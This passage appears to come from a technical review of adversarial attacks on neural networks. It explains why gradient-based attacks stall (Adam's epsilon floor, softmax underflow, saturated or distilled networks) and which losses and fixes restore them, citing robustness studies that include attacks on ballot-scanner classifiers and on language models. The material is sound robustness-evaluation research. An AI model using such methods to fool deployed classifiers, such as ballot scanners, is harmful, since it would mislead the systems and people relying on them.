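An attacker can also run the power method directly instead of arriving at it through gradient ascent. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) did this in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* to build universal perturbations for image classifiers. They computed a hidden layer's Jacobian at each of 64 images and stacked the Jacobians into one matrix, so that a single perturbation would disturb the layer on all 64 images. For an early layer of VGG-19, such a matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. The power method needs only products of the matrix and its transpose with vectors, which automatic differentiation can compute without storing the matrix.

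Their version allows different norms for input and output. A $(p,q)$-singular vector maximises the $q$-norm of the output change among inputs with $p$-norm 1, and they used $p=\infty$ and $q=10$. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the best perturbations changed the predicted label of 60% of 50,000 images for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50. Perturbations computed from as few as 16 images still reached 56%. So the leading singular vector of a locally linearised layer is a strong attack on real nonlinear classifiers, however small the layer's smallest singular values are.

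However, the leading singular value was a poor predictor of damage. In VGG-19, a layer with a value of 785 gave the 60% result, while a deeper layer with a value of 3,064 gave 52% and one with 1,275 gave only 33%. A perturbation can change a hidden layer a great deal without changing the network's output as much, because the remaining layers may shrink the change.

### An $L_\infty$ budget can trap even a linear attack

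The guarantee of convergence holds for $L_2$ budgets. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the search can stop at a weak perturbation even when the matrix is well-conditioned. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are 4 along $(1,1)$ and 2 along $(1,-1)$, a condition number of 2. The best perturbation is $(c,c)$, which moves the output by $5.66c$. At $(c,-c)$ the output moves by only $2.83c$, but the gradient there is proportional to $(1,-1)$, so every further sign step pushes against the same corner of the budget and the clipping undoes it. Small sign steps end at one of the two weak corners from one in five uniformly random starting points.

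Under an $L_2$ budget, raw-gradient steps would move away from the direction $(1,-1)$ after the slightest disturbance. Roth and colleagues list maximising an $L_2$ output distance under an $L_\infty$ budget as NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds the maximum. Most published attacks on images use $L_\infty$ budgets, so a weak result may come from this difficulty and not from small singular values. Random restarts are the obvious remedy, and in this example ten of them would almost never all fail.

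### The first gradient

The gradient of the squared output distance is zero at the clean input, so an attack has to start from a small random perturbation. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, where they trained classifiers to give similar predictions for neighbouring inputs. Their objective, a divergence that measures how far the predicted probabilities move, also has zero gradient at the clean input. The first-order approximation behind FGSM therefore doesn't work, so they used the second-order approximation $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The best small perturbation lies along the leading eigenvector of $H$, which they approximated by power iteration from a random direction.

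For the squared distance between the outputs of a deterministic network, $H$ is $2J^\top J$. An attack that starts from a small random $\delta_0$ therefore begins with the gradient

$$\nabla L\approx 2J^\top J\delta_0 .$$

The Jacobian first shrinks the difference between the two outputs, which makes the error signal small, and then shrinks that signal again during backpropagation. Along a direction with singular value $\sigma_i$, the gradient's component is $2\sigma_i^2$ times that of $\delta_0$, so a singular value of $10^{-5}$ and an initial component of $10^{-3}$ give about $2\times10^{-13}$.

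Such a tiny gradient can still be useful. Miyato and colleagues computed theirs at a distance of $10^{-6}$ from the input and then divided it by its length. One iteration was enough for good training results. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced the training method TRADES, whose inner attack also starts close to the clean input, with Gaussian noise multiplied by 0.001, and continues with sign steps. Both procedures use scale-invariant updates, so a small first gradient does no harm as long as the arithmetic does not round it to zero.

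### Losing the scale and losing the direction

If the layers multiply the whole gradient by $10^{-8}$, only its scale changes, and sign steps or normalised steps correct this completely. It is worse when the layers shrink one component much more than another, because the gradient's direction then shifts away from a change that would have been more damaging farther from the input. Rescaling the whole gradient cannot restore that component's relative size.

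Adam's step size is largely independent of the gradient's scale until the gradient becomes about as small as the constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$. *EAdam Optimizer* (2020) proposes a variant that adds $\epsilon$ to the running average of squared gradients at every step, before taking the square root. With Adam's usual averaging constant of 0.999, these additions accumulate and raise the threshold to about 0.003, roughly 300,000 times higher than standard Adam's for the same $\epsilon$. An attacker who switched from Adam to EAdam would therefore lose scale invariance at gradients that standard Adam can handle.

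When gradients are far below the floor, Adam is ordinary gradient ascent with a step size of $\alpha/\epsilon$. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) proves the corresponding result for training, that Adam converges at the same rate as plain stochastic gradient descent if $\epsilon$ is large enough.

The floor also causes problems in practice, although the measurements come from training rather than attacks. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) tracked the gradients of a language model with 4.8 billion parameters and found that the updates shrank once the typical gradient size fell to $10^{-8}$. Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the model's loss. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) found that too small an $\epsilon$ makes training unstable, and proposed the variant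 Adam-atan2 as an alternative to tuning $\epsilon$.

Averaging over a batch can also push gradients towards the floor. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports this problem in its own training runs and sets $\epsilon$ to $6.25\times10^{-10}$ to avoid it. A universal attack that averages its loss over many inputs can have the same problem. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues instead sum the loss over the batch, which keeps the gradient larger.

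### A plateau that hides a damaging change

In a nonlinear network, the output can have a small slope at the clean input and still change a lot further away. In a made-up autoencoder with one input, the encoder computes $z=10x$ and the decoder outputs $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4(z-4))$. At the clean input $x=0$, the sigmoid's argument is $-16$, the output is about $10^{-7}$, and its slope with respect to $x$ is about $4.5\times10^{-6}$. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can still raise the argument to 4 and the output to 0.98.

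When an attack starts at a perturbation of 0.001, the squared-distance gradient is about $4\times10^{-14}$, so each Adam step with the default $\epsilon$ is about four millionths of a full step. At a step size of $10^{-4}$, which Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used for four of their models, the perturbation moves by $4\times10^{-7}$ in a thousand steps. The gradient grows as the perturbation approaches the steep part of the sigmoid, but Adam takes more than five million steps to reach it.

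The table gives the output change after 10,000 steps of size $10^{-4}$ for several updates.

| Update and objective | Start at $0.001$ | Start at $-0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, squared distance | $5\times10^{-9}$ | $4\times10^{-9}$ |
| Adam, $\epsilon=10^{-15}$, squared distance | 0.98 | $10^{-7}$ |
| Adam, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, plain distance | 0.98 | $10^{-7}$ |
| Sign steps, squared distance | 0.98 | $10^{-7}$ |

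Three different changes make the attack work from the positive start. Using the plain distance works because its derivative is the slope, about $5\times10^{-6}$, which is well above Adam's floor. Many descriptions of an attack would not mention whether the attacker squares the distance, but here squaring it reduces the damage from nearly the maximum to almost none.

Every method in the table fails from the negative start. The output is slightly lower at $-0.001$ than at 0, so moving further down increases the distance from the clean output, and the gradient correctly points that way. But the output cannot fall below zero, so the total change on that side is at most $10^{-7}$, nearly nine million times smaller than the change possible on the other side. The quadratic approximation $\delta^\top J^\top J\delta$ has the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$, so it cannot be used to choose the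 sign. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) makes the same point about the method of Miyato and colleagues, where both $v$ and $-v$ are leading eigenvectors, and proposes computing the divergence for both and keeping the vector with the larger one. At full budget, that check immediately identifies the damaging side of the sigmoid.

Starting further from the clean input also helps. The squared-distance gradient exceeds $10^{-8}$ at perturbations above about 0.12, so a start drawn uniformly from the whole budget has about a 38% chance of letting default Adam run at half speed or better. Mądry and colleagues' PGD uses such starts. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues' universal attack starts with noise much smaller than the budget, which in this example would leave default Adam on the plateau every time.

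The attack on this network weakens because the sigmoid's slope is tiny at the clean input and large elsewhere. Neither layer is ill-conditioned. Each has one input and one output, with weights of 10 and 4, so its condition number is 1. Profiling the weight matrices would therefore not reveal the problem.

### When a stronger direction takes over

With a second input and a second output, uneven singular values do weaken the attack. Suppose the first input passes through the same encoder and sigmoid, and the second output is 0.1 times the second input. At the clean input, the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(4.5\times10^{-6},\,0.1)$, with a condition number of about 22,000. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the best perturbation is almost entirely in the first input and changes the output by 0.98.

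At the starting point $(0.001,\,0.001)$, the gradient is about $(4\times10^{-14},\,2\times10^{-5})$. Normalising the step corrects for the gradient's small scale, but the step still moves almost entirely along the second input. The attack ends at $(0,\,0.5)$ with an output change of 0.05, about a twentieth of the maximum. Power iteration on the local Jacobian correctly finds the leading singular direction at the clean input, but that direction is the wrong one when the budget extends beyond the plateau.

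Sign steps treat each coordinate separately, so they move both inputs equally fast. Under the $L_2$ budget they end at about $(0.35,\,0.35)$, short of the steep part of the sigmoid, and change the output by 0.14. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, both inputs can reach 0.5 and the output changes by the full 0.98. This success depends on the singular directions lining up with the input coordinates. In an image, the singular directions would normally be patterns spread over many pixels. If the example is rotated by 45 degrees, the sum of the two inputs drives the sigmoid and their difference drives the weak linear output. The gradient then comes almost entirely from the difference, so its two coordinates have opposite signs. Sign steps raise one input and lower the other until they reach the edge of the budget. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.35, they change the output by 0.05, while raising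 both inputs together would change it by 0.98. Adam follows the same path, and lowering its $\epsilon$ does not help.

### When a latent attack makes things worse

If the decoder shrinks the gradient, an attacker may be tempted to bypass it and maximise the latent change alone. A linear pair shows the risk:

$$\text{encoder }\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{decoder }\begin{pmatrix}0.001&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

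With an $L_2$ budget of $c$, the latent attack converges to $(c,0)$, because this moves the latent representation by $10c$, ten times as far as spending the budget on the second input would. The decoder then shrinks this to an output change of $0.01c$. The output attack works on the product of the two matrices, $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,1)$. It converges to $(0,c)$ and changes the output by $c$, 100 times as much as the latent attack does.

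The decoder's small singular value, 0.001, does not weaken the output attack, although the usual reading of its condition number of 1,000 predicts that it would. The decoder suppresses the gradient along the first input, but that input hardly affects the reconstruction, so the attack is more effective when it leaves that input mostly unchanged. (Under an $L_\infty$ budget the two attacks would be the same here, since each would move both inputs as far as allowed.) The VGG-19 results show a milder form of this mismatch in a trained network, where the hidden layer that moved most was not the one whose disturbance fooled the classifier most often.

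### The conditions the claim needs

For a linear network and an $L_2$ budget, then, a small singular value does not weaken the output attack. The attack finds the maximum as long as its updates do not stall because of the gradient's scale, so no other objective can beat it. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues argue for a combined objective that includes latent distances, because a nearly singular decoder makes the output attack's gradient vanish while the latent distance still supplies an update. They argue that this update can help once the perturbation leaves the ill-conditioned region. Their argument needs three conditions that a near-zero singular value does not guarantee: the ill-conditioning must be confined to a region, the budget must reach beyond that region, and the latent update must lead out of it toward greater output damage.

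Such a region weakens an attack only if the attack starts inside it and fails to cross it. The attack may fail to cross because its step size depends on the gradient's scale, or because a stronger local direction leads it elsewhere. A small singular value contributes to the first kind of failure only if it affects the directions the attack would have to follow, and to the second only if it is small relative to the others.

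Roth and colleagues offer some evidence that the Jacobians of trained classifiers change enough for this to matter. In a normally trained network, the largest singular value rose considerably with distance from a test image, so the gradient at the image understated the sensitivity nearby. In adversarially trained networks it stayed low, and the linear approximation held up to about the perturbation size allowed in training. The gradient should therefore miss more of the possible damage in normally trained networks, which include most autoencoders, but the experiments did not test autoencoders.

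The autoencoder results fit the claim loosely. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues' combined objective gained most on NVAE, the autoencoder with the most widespread ill-conditioning. But it also beat the best standard attack on TC-VAE by up to 12.66%, although TC-VAE had no very high condition numbers, and they concede that something besides gradient degradation must be involved. They also compared gradient histograms for NVAE and DiffAE. The standard attacks' gradients clustered near zero, while the new attack's were larger and more spread out. However, multiplying any loss by 1,000 would also widen its gradient histogram, and would leave Adam's path unchanged unless the gradients were near $\epsilon$. The evidence would be stronger if the histograms showed what share of the gradients lay below $10^{-8}$, or if a run with a smaller $\epsilon$ closed the gap between the standard and new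 attacks.

Their results for Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 are harder to explain by a plateau. In the examples they show, the advantage over other attacks is clearest at small budgets, and they report that the other attacks catch up at larger ones. In the sigmoid example, by contrast, the missed damage grows with the budget, from about $6\times10^{-6}$ at a budget of 0.1 to 0.98 at 0.5. The other attacks may catch up only because a badly garbled answer cannot get much worse. They also maximise different objectives, so the difference in results need not come from shrunken gradients.

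## Saturated outputs and rounding errors in classifiers

A classifier's error signal shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, and the computer can round it to zero before the backward pass reaches any hidden layer. The attack's input gradient is then zero too, however well-conditioned the layers are.

### The softmax error signal

The softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_n$ into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy for the correct label $y$ is then

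$$L=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$. The first term adds $-1$ for the correct label and nothing for the others. Together they give the error signal described earlier, which is the probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct label, so its entries sum to zero.

With two classes and a gap of $\Delta$ between the correct logit and the wrong one, the error signal is $(-q,\,q)$, where $q=1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, which is roughly $e^{-\Delta}$ for large $\Delta$. At a gap of 5, $q$ is 0.0067, and at a gap of 20 it is about $2\times10^{-9}$. In exact arithmetic, a small $q$ would only shrink the gradient, and steps that use only the gradient's sign would be unaffected.

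### Two thresholds in 32-bit arithmetic

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Softmax software usually subtracts the largest logit from every logit first, so for two classes whose logits differ by $\Delta$, it computes the top probability as $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Once $\Delta$ reaches $24\ln 2\approx 16.6$, $e^{-\Delta}$ is at most $2^{-24}$, so adding it to 1 has no effect and the computed top probability is exactly 1.

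The wrong class's probability stays above zero at much larger gaps, because floating-point numbers can be far smaller than the spacing between numbers near 1. The smallest positive 32-bit number is $2^{-149}$, about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so $e^{-\Delta}$ underflows to zero only at a gap of about 103. Numbers below about $1.2\times10^{-38}$, called subnormal, have fewer significant digits, and some hardware settings replace them with zero, which lowers the limit to a gap of about 87.

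| Format | Gap at which the top probability becomes exactly 1 | Gap at which the other probability underflows |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.4 |

Yu and Xu (2023) give the same underflow thresholds in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*. Between the two 32-bit thresholds, the computed error signal is $(0,\,q)$ instead of $(-q,\,q)$, so the attack's gradient keeps the term that raises the wrong logit but loses the term that lowers the correct one.

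Losing the correct logit's term to rounding can reverse the effect of a step. Suppose the correct logit has gradient $(4,1)$ with respect to two inputs and the wrong logit has gradient $(1,2)$. The exact loss gradient is proportional to their difference, $(-3,1)$, and a sign step using it narrows the gap between the logits by 4 per unit of step size. The rounded gradient is proportional to $(1,2)$, and a sign step using it widens the gap by 2 per unit. If the two logits always move in opposite directions, as they may in a two-class network, losing one term leaves the gradient's direction unchanged.

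Adam's steps start to shrink at about the same point, but for a different reason. At a gap of 18.4, $q$ is $10^{-8}$, the usual value of Adam's $\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ is no longer negligible relative to the gradient unless the Jacobian amplifies the gradient.

### Distilled and saturated networks

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation to protect against adversarial examples. The defender trains a network, then trains it again on the class probabilities it produced for the training data. The softmax divides all logits by a constant, called the temperature, during training but not at test time. With a temperature of 100, a gap of 2 between the divided logits in training becomes a gap of 200 at test time, which is large enough to cause underflow in 32-bit arithmetic.

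Defensive distillation seemed very effective in early tests. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also withstood FGSM, an attack it was not originally designed to face. But FGSM leaves an image unchanged wherever the gradient is exactly zero, so the test could have given the same result even if the images were easy to attack.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the attacks' failure to the enlarged softmax inputs. They shrank those inputs and made two other minor changes to a standard attack, which then made the network give a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of handwritten digits by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their paper *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary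 networks, whereas distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Papernot and colleagues later extended defensive distillation to deal with numerical instabilities in the original method.

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) added a training penalty that pushed every layer's units into the flat parts of their activation functions, an idea they took from the switch-like behaviour of nerve-cell branches. Under an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, a saturated network with sigmoid units kept 94.43% accuracy, while an ordinary one fell to 0% and an adversarially trained one to 81.71%. A saturated convolutional network kept 98.45%.

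Nayebi and Ganguli argued that the robustness was real. They found that the classes formed widely separated clusters inside the network, and that an input could change a lot while the output probabilities changed little. The second observation is weak evidence, because the probabilities hardly change when the softmax is saturated, even if the logits are changing quickly in favour of a different label.

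Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained similar networks and examined their gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, over 98% of gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the others.

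Brendel and Bethge solved this problem by computing the gradient on a copy of the network with lower-gain sigmoids. Lowering the gain barely changes activations that are already close to 0 or 1, but it makes the gradient computable. When they applied the resulting FGSM step to the original network, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In the saturated ReLU network, it was the softmax that had saturated, and scaling down its inputs reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. Because they did not have the original code, they did not claim that the networks of Nayebi and Ganguli would fail in the same way.

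Numerical problems sometimes come from how the loss is constructed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image a uniform grey. Computing the cross-entropy required taking a further logarithm of the defence's output, which made the calculation very unstable. This instability is the paper's suspected explanation for the high reported accuracy.

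### Ballot scanners

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that nobody had tried to defend. Each one labels a 40 by 50 pixel image of a ballot bubble as filled in or empty. The concern is that a compromised printing firm could supply ballots with bubbles that look empty but register as votes.

Mahmood and colleagues trained each model on two greyscale datasets. Gray-B has 42,679 clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles. Gray-C adds 423,703 artificial "swatches" close to the border between a mark and a blank. The models ranged from a linear support vector machine (SVM) with 2,001 parameters to transformers with about 56 million.

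To look for zero gradients, they ran PGD for 20 steps with a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.00155, so the steps add up to exactly the budget. They used 500 correctly classified marks and 500 correctly classified non-marks from the bubble images, and the same numbers from the swatches. They counted the images for which every entry of the gradient was exactly zero at the first step.

| Model and training data | Bubbles: marks | Bubbles: non-marks | Swatches: marks | Swatches: non-marks |
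|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Gray-B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-B | 500 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | 500 | 500 | 496 | 500 |
| SVM, Gray-C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-C | 498 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | 23 | 156 | 304 | 60 |

SimpleCNN is a small network with three convolutional layers, and ResNet-20 is a deeper one with skip connections. Without a random start, an image with a zero gradient at the first step stays unchanged for all 20 steps. Mahmood and colleagues point out that random starts help only sometimes, because the gradient can still be zero at the random starting point.

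The Gray-B results for SimpleCNN fit the two thresholds well. For non-marks the average top probability was 1.0, but the wrong class still had an average probability of about $10^{-21}$, and no gradient was zero. For marks the wrong class had a probability of 0.0, and all 500 gradients were zero. (Some average probabilities reported for Gray-C do not add up to 1, as softmax outputs must, so they are harder to use.)

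As a check, Mahmood and colleagues worked through the last layer of ResNet-20 by hand for two similar-looking swatches, both of them marks. Swatch A had logits of 49.218 and −48.582 and a zero gradient, while swatch B had logits of 18.516 and −18.059 and a nonzero gradient. For A, the exponentials are $2.4\times10^{21}$ and $8.0\times10^{-22}$, and they found that the second probability underflows, leaving an error signal of $(0,0)$. For B, the second probability is $1.3\times10^{-16}$.

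B's gap of 36.6 is also far above 16.6, so in strict 32-bit arithmetic its top probability should round to 1 as well. Its gradient is nonzero only because the wrong class still has a tiny probability. A's second probability is about $3.4\times10^{-43}$, which is subnormal but still above the smallest positive 32-bit number. It becomes zero only if the software or hardware discards subnormal numbers, so the underflow explanation depends on that setting. Mahmood and colleagues add that PyTorch's default format for convolutions on recent graphics cards keeps only 10 binary digits after the leading 1, which may make zero gradients more common. They did not test 64-bit arithmetic, where A's gap of 97.8 is far too small to cause underflow.

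They then attacked the models with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using either the cross-entropy or the difference between the two logits. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 bubble images that each model still classified correctly.

| Model and training data | Loss | 8/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
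| | logit difference | 100 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | cross-entropy | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| | logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-C | cross-entropy | 82.5 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| | logit difference | 82.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, Gray-C | cross-entropy | 100 | 2.0 | 0 | 45.3 |
| | logit difference | 100 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker turn a filled bubble into a blank one, but the cross-entropy attack on the first ResNet-20 did not change any labels. SimpleCNN's 49.8% matches the share of images with a zero first gradient, 498 of 1,000. On the second ResNet-20, only 179 of 1,000 images had a zero gradient at the start, so the attack must have got stuck later on many of the others.

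The choice of loss made practically no difference for the SVM and the transformer CaiT, so cross-entropy attacks do not fail on every model, even in this setting. The models on which they failed were convolutional networks with extreme confidence, presumably because filled and blank bubbles are so easy to distinguish that training drives the logits far apart.

Mahmood and colleagues attacked images of blank bubbles using the logit difference and a budget of 16/255. Before printing, the SVM, SimpleCNN and VGG-16 all misclassified every attacked image. After the images were printed and scanned, the SVM still misclassified all of them, while SimpleCNN and VGG-16 misclassified none.

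### Losses that work on the logits

The simplest remedy is to leave out the softmax. The logit margin, which goes back to Carlini and Wagner, is

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y .$$

The margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it becomes positive exactly when the predicted label changes. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $-1$ for the correct class, $+1$ for the strongest wrong class and $0$ for all others, however confident the classifier is.

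Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, divide the margin by another difference to get the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). Let $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge\dots$ be the logits in decreasing order. Then

$$L_{\text{DLR}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

Adding a constant to all logits, or multiplying them by a positive constant, changes neither this value nor the predicted label. For a correctly classified input, the value lies between −1 and 0. The version for a chosen wrong label $t$ has $z_y-z_t$ in the numerator and $z_{(1)}-(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})/2$ in the denominator.

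DLR needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator, the logit margin, for their two-class ballots. They note that this worked even though the loss was no longer scale-invariant, as one would expect when each step uses only the gradient's sign.

Yu and Xu keep the cross-entropy but rescale the logits first. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is

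$$L_{\text{MIFPE}}=\mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T\,z}{\Delta},\,y\right),\qquad \Delta=z_{(1)}-z_{(2)},\quad T=1 .$$

The attack recomputes $\Delta$ at every step but treats it as a constant during backpropagation. After rescaling, the gap between the top two logits is always 1, so nothing underflows, and every logit still contributes. (Gupta and Ajanthan also rescale the logits, but derive the factor from the network's Jacobian.)

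The losses differ in their error signals as well as in numerical safety. The next table gives these signals for two made-up sets of three logits, with the correct class first. Each signal is scaled so that the entry for the strongest wrong class is 1, since sign steps depend only on the proportions between entries.

| Loss | Logits $(30,\,10,\,5)$ | Logits $(1,\,0.99,\,0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, exact | $(-1.01,\ 1,\ 0.01)$ | $(-1.61,\ 1,\ 0.61)$ |
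| Cross-entropy, 32-bit | $(0,\ 1,\ 0.01)$ | $(-1.61,\ 1,\ 0.61)$ |
| Logit margin | $(-1,\ 1,\ 0)$ | $(-1,\ 1,\ 0)$ |
| DLR | $(-0.2,\ 1,\ -0.8)$ | $(-0.98,\ 1,\ -0.02)$ |
| MIFPE | $(-1.78,\ 1,\ 0.78)$ | $(-1,\ 1,\ 0)$ |

At the first set, DLR puts four times as much weight on lowering the third logit as on lowering the correct one. Lowering the third logit raises the loss by enlarging the denominator, but it brings the input no closer to a wrong label. At the second set, where the label is about to change, the cross-entropy still puts a lot of weight on the third class, while MIFPE puts most of its weight on the correct class and the closest wrong one.

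### How much of the gain comes from rounding

Yu and Xu attribute MIFPE's advantage to smaller rounding errors. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, turn this into a theory and derive the best scale. They write the gradient of the rescaled cross-entropy, for a still correctly classified input, as a sum over differences between neighbouring logits. With $c=t/\Delta$, the leading term is

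$$c\,(1-p_{(1)})\,\nabla_x(z_{(2)}-z_{(1)}),$$

where $p_{(1)}$ is the top probability after rescaling. This term matters most because an untargeted attack has to bring $z_{(2)}$ above $z_{(1)}$. They assume a largest possible rounding error $\epsilon_{\max}$, which is $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers, and divide it by the size of the term to bound the relative error. The gradient of the logit difference does not depend on $t$, so the bound is lowest where $c(1-p_{(1)})$ is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

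$$t^*=\frac{\Delta\,B\,(B-1)}{-S},\qquad B=\sum_j e^{c(z_j-z_{(1)})},\quad S=\sum_j (z_j-z_{(1)})\,e^{c(z_j-z_{(1)})}.$$

Both $B$ and $S$ contain $t$, so the formula is an equation that must be solved for $t$. The T-MIFPE loss uses $t^*$ in place of $T=1$ and recomputes it at every step. Once an untargeted attack has changed the label, the rule becomes $t^*=\max\{1,\ \lambda(z_{(1)}-z_{(2)})/(z_{(1)}-z_y)\}$, where $\lambda$ is the underflow threshold. This change of rule cannot affect the measured accuracy, because the attack has already succeeded on that input.

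For two classes, the condition reduces to $e^{t}(t-1)=1$, so $t^*$ is about 1.28, and the error bound at $T=1$ is only 3.5% above its minimum. With ten classes and all nine wrong ones tied, $t^*$ is 2.1 and the bound at $T=1$ is 43% above its minimum, which still matters little because the error is only about one part in a million. The theory therefore predicts hardly any improvement over MIFPE, which agrees with the experiments.

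Yu and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps with each loss on published defended models. The table gives the percent accuracy under attack for four CIFAR-10 models at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The last column comes from a public leaderboard and an ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
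| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.21 |

T-MIFPE beat MIFPE by at most 0.2 percentage points on any model, and it was slightly worse on the two ImageNet models. These differences may be noise, since the experiments used a single random seed. The paper claims consistent gains over GAMA-PGD, a 100-step attack, but its results show GAMA-PGD ahead on four models, two on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet. The experiments included no targeted attacks.

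The neural level sets model is a clear case of underflow. Yu and Xu found that its logit gaps were roughly 5,000 to 25,000, so large that the exponentials in the softmax underflow even in 64-bit arithmetic. Replacing the loss removed 39 points of false robustness, but the plain logit margin worked as well as MIFPE.

Rounding is a poor explanation for the results on the other models. In the TRADES model the gaps stay below 10, so nothing underflows and 32-bit rounding errors are tiny. Yu and Xu repeated the attack on this model in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed, and the attack weakened similarly at small values of $T$ in all three formats. They conclude that higher precision does not help. A more natural conclusion is that rounding was not the problem, since 64-bit numbers have 29 more binary digits of precision than 32-bit ones and would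 have removed nearly all of the rounding error.

A related flaw in the theory is that it treats $\epsilon_{\max}$ as a fixed amount, when floating-point rounding errors normally shrink with the number being rounded. A fixed error is realistic mainly for subnormal numbers, which 16-bit arithmetic reaches quickly but 32-bit arithmetic rarely reaches.

The change in direction is a more plausible explanation. Yu and Xu tracked inputs on which the cross-entropy attack failed and MIFPE succeeded. Under the cross-entropy, the gap fell almost to zero within a few steps and then stayed just above it, while under MIFPE it kept falling and the label changed. They attribute this to rounding errors that grow near the boundary. But the logits $(1,\,0.99,\,0.5)$ above would produce the same pattern in exact arithmetic, because the cross-entropy attack keeps raising the third logit even though only the second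 class can overtake the first. In a model trained with hypersphere embedding, all gaps were below 1, so the softmax was too flat rather than saturated. The cross-entropy attack left that model's accuracy at 61.43%, compared with 53.85% for MIFPE.

### When the margin itself misleads

The gradient of the logit margin can also point in the wrong direction. It is the sum of two terms, one for raising the strongest wrong logit and one for lowering the correct logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes cases where the two terms point in opposite directions and the attack follows the larger one and gets stuck.

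In an example classifier with one input, the clean value is $x=0$ and the perturbation budget is 2. The correct logit is $5-3x$ between $-0.5$ and 1 and constant outside that range. The wrong logit is $-x$ for $x\ge-1$ and rises by 8 per unit further to the left. At the clean input, moving left raises the wrong logit at a rate of 1, while moving right lowers the correct logit at a rate of 3. The second effect is larger, so the margin (the wrong logit minus the correct one) increases to the right and the attack moves that way. It stops at $x=1$ with a margin of −3, where the label is still correct. At $x=-2$, which is also within the budget, the margin is 2.5 and the label is wrong.

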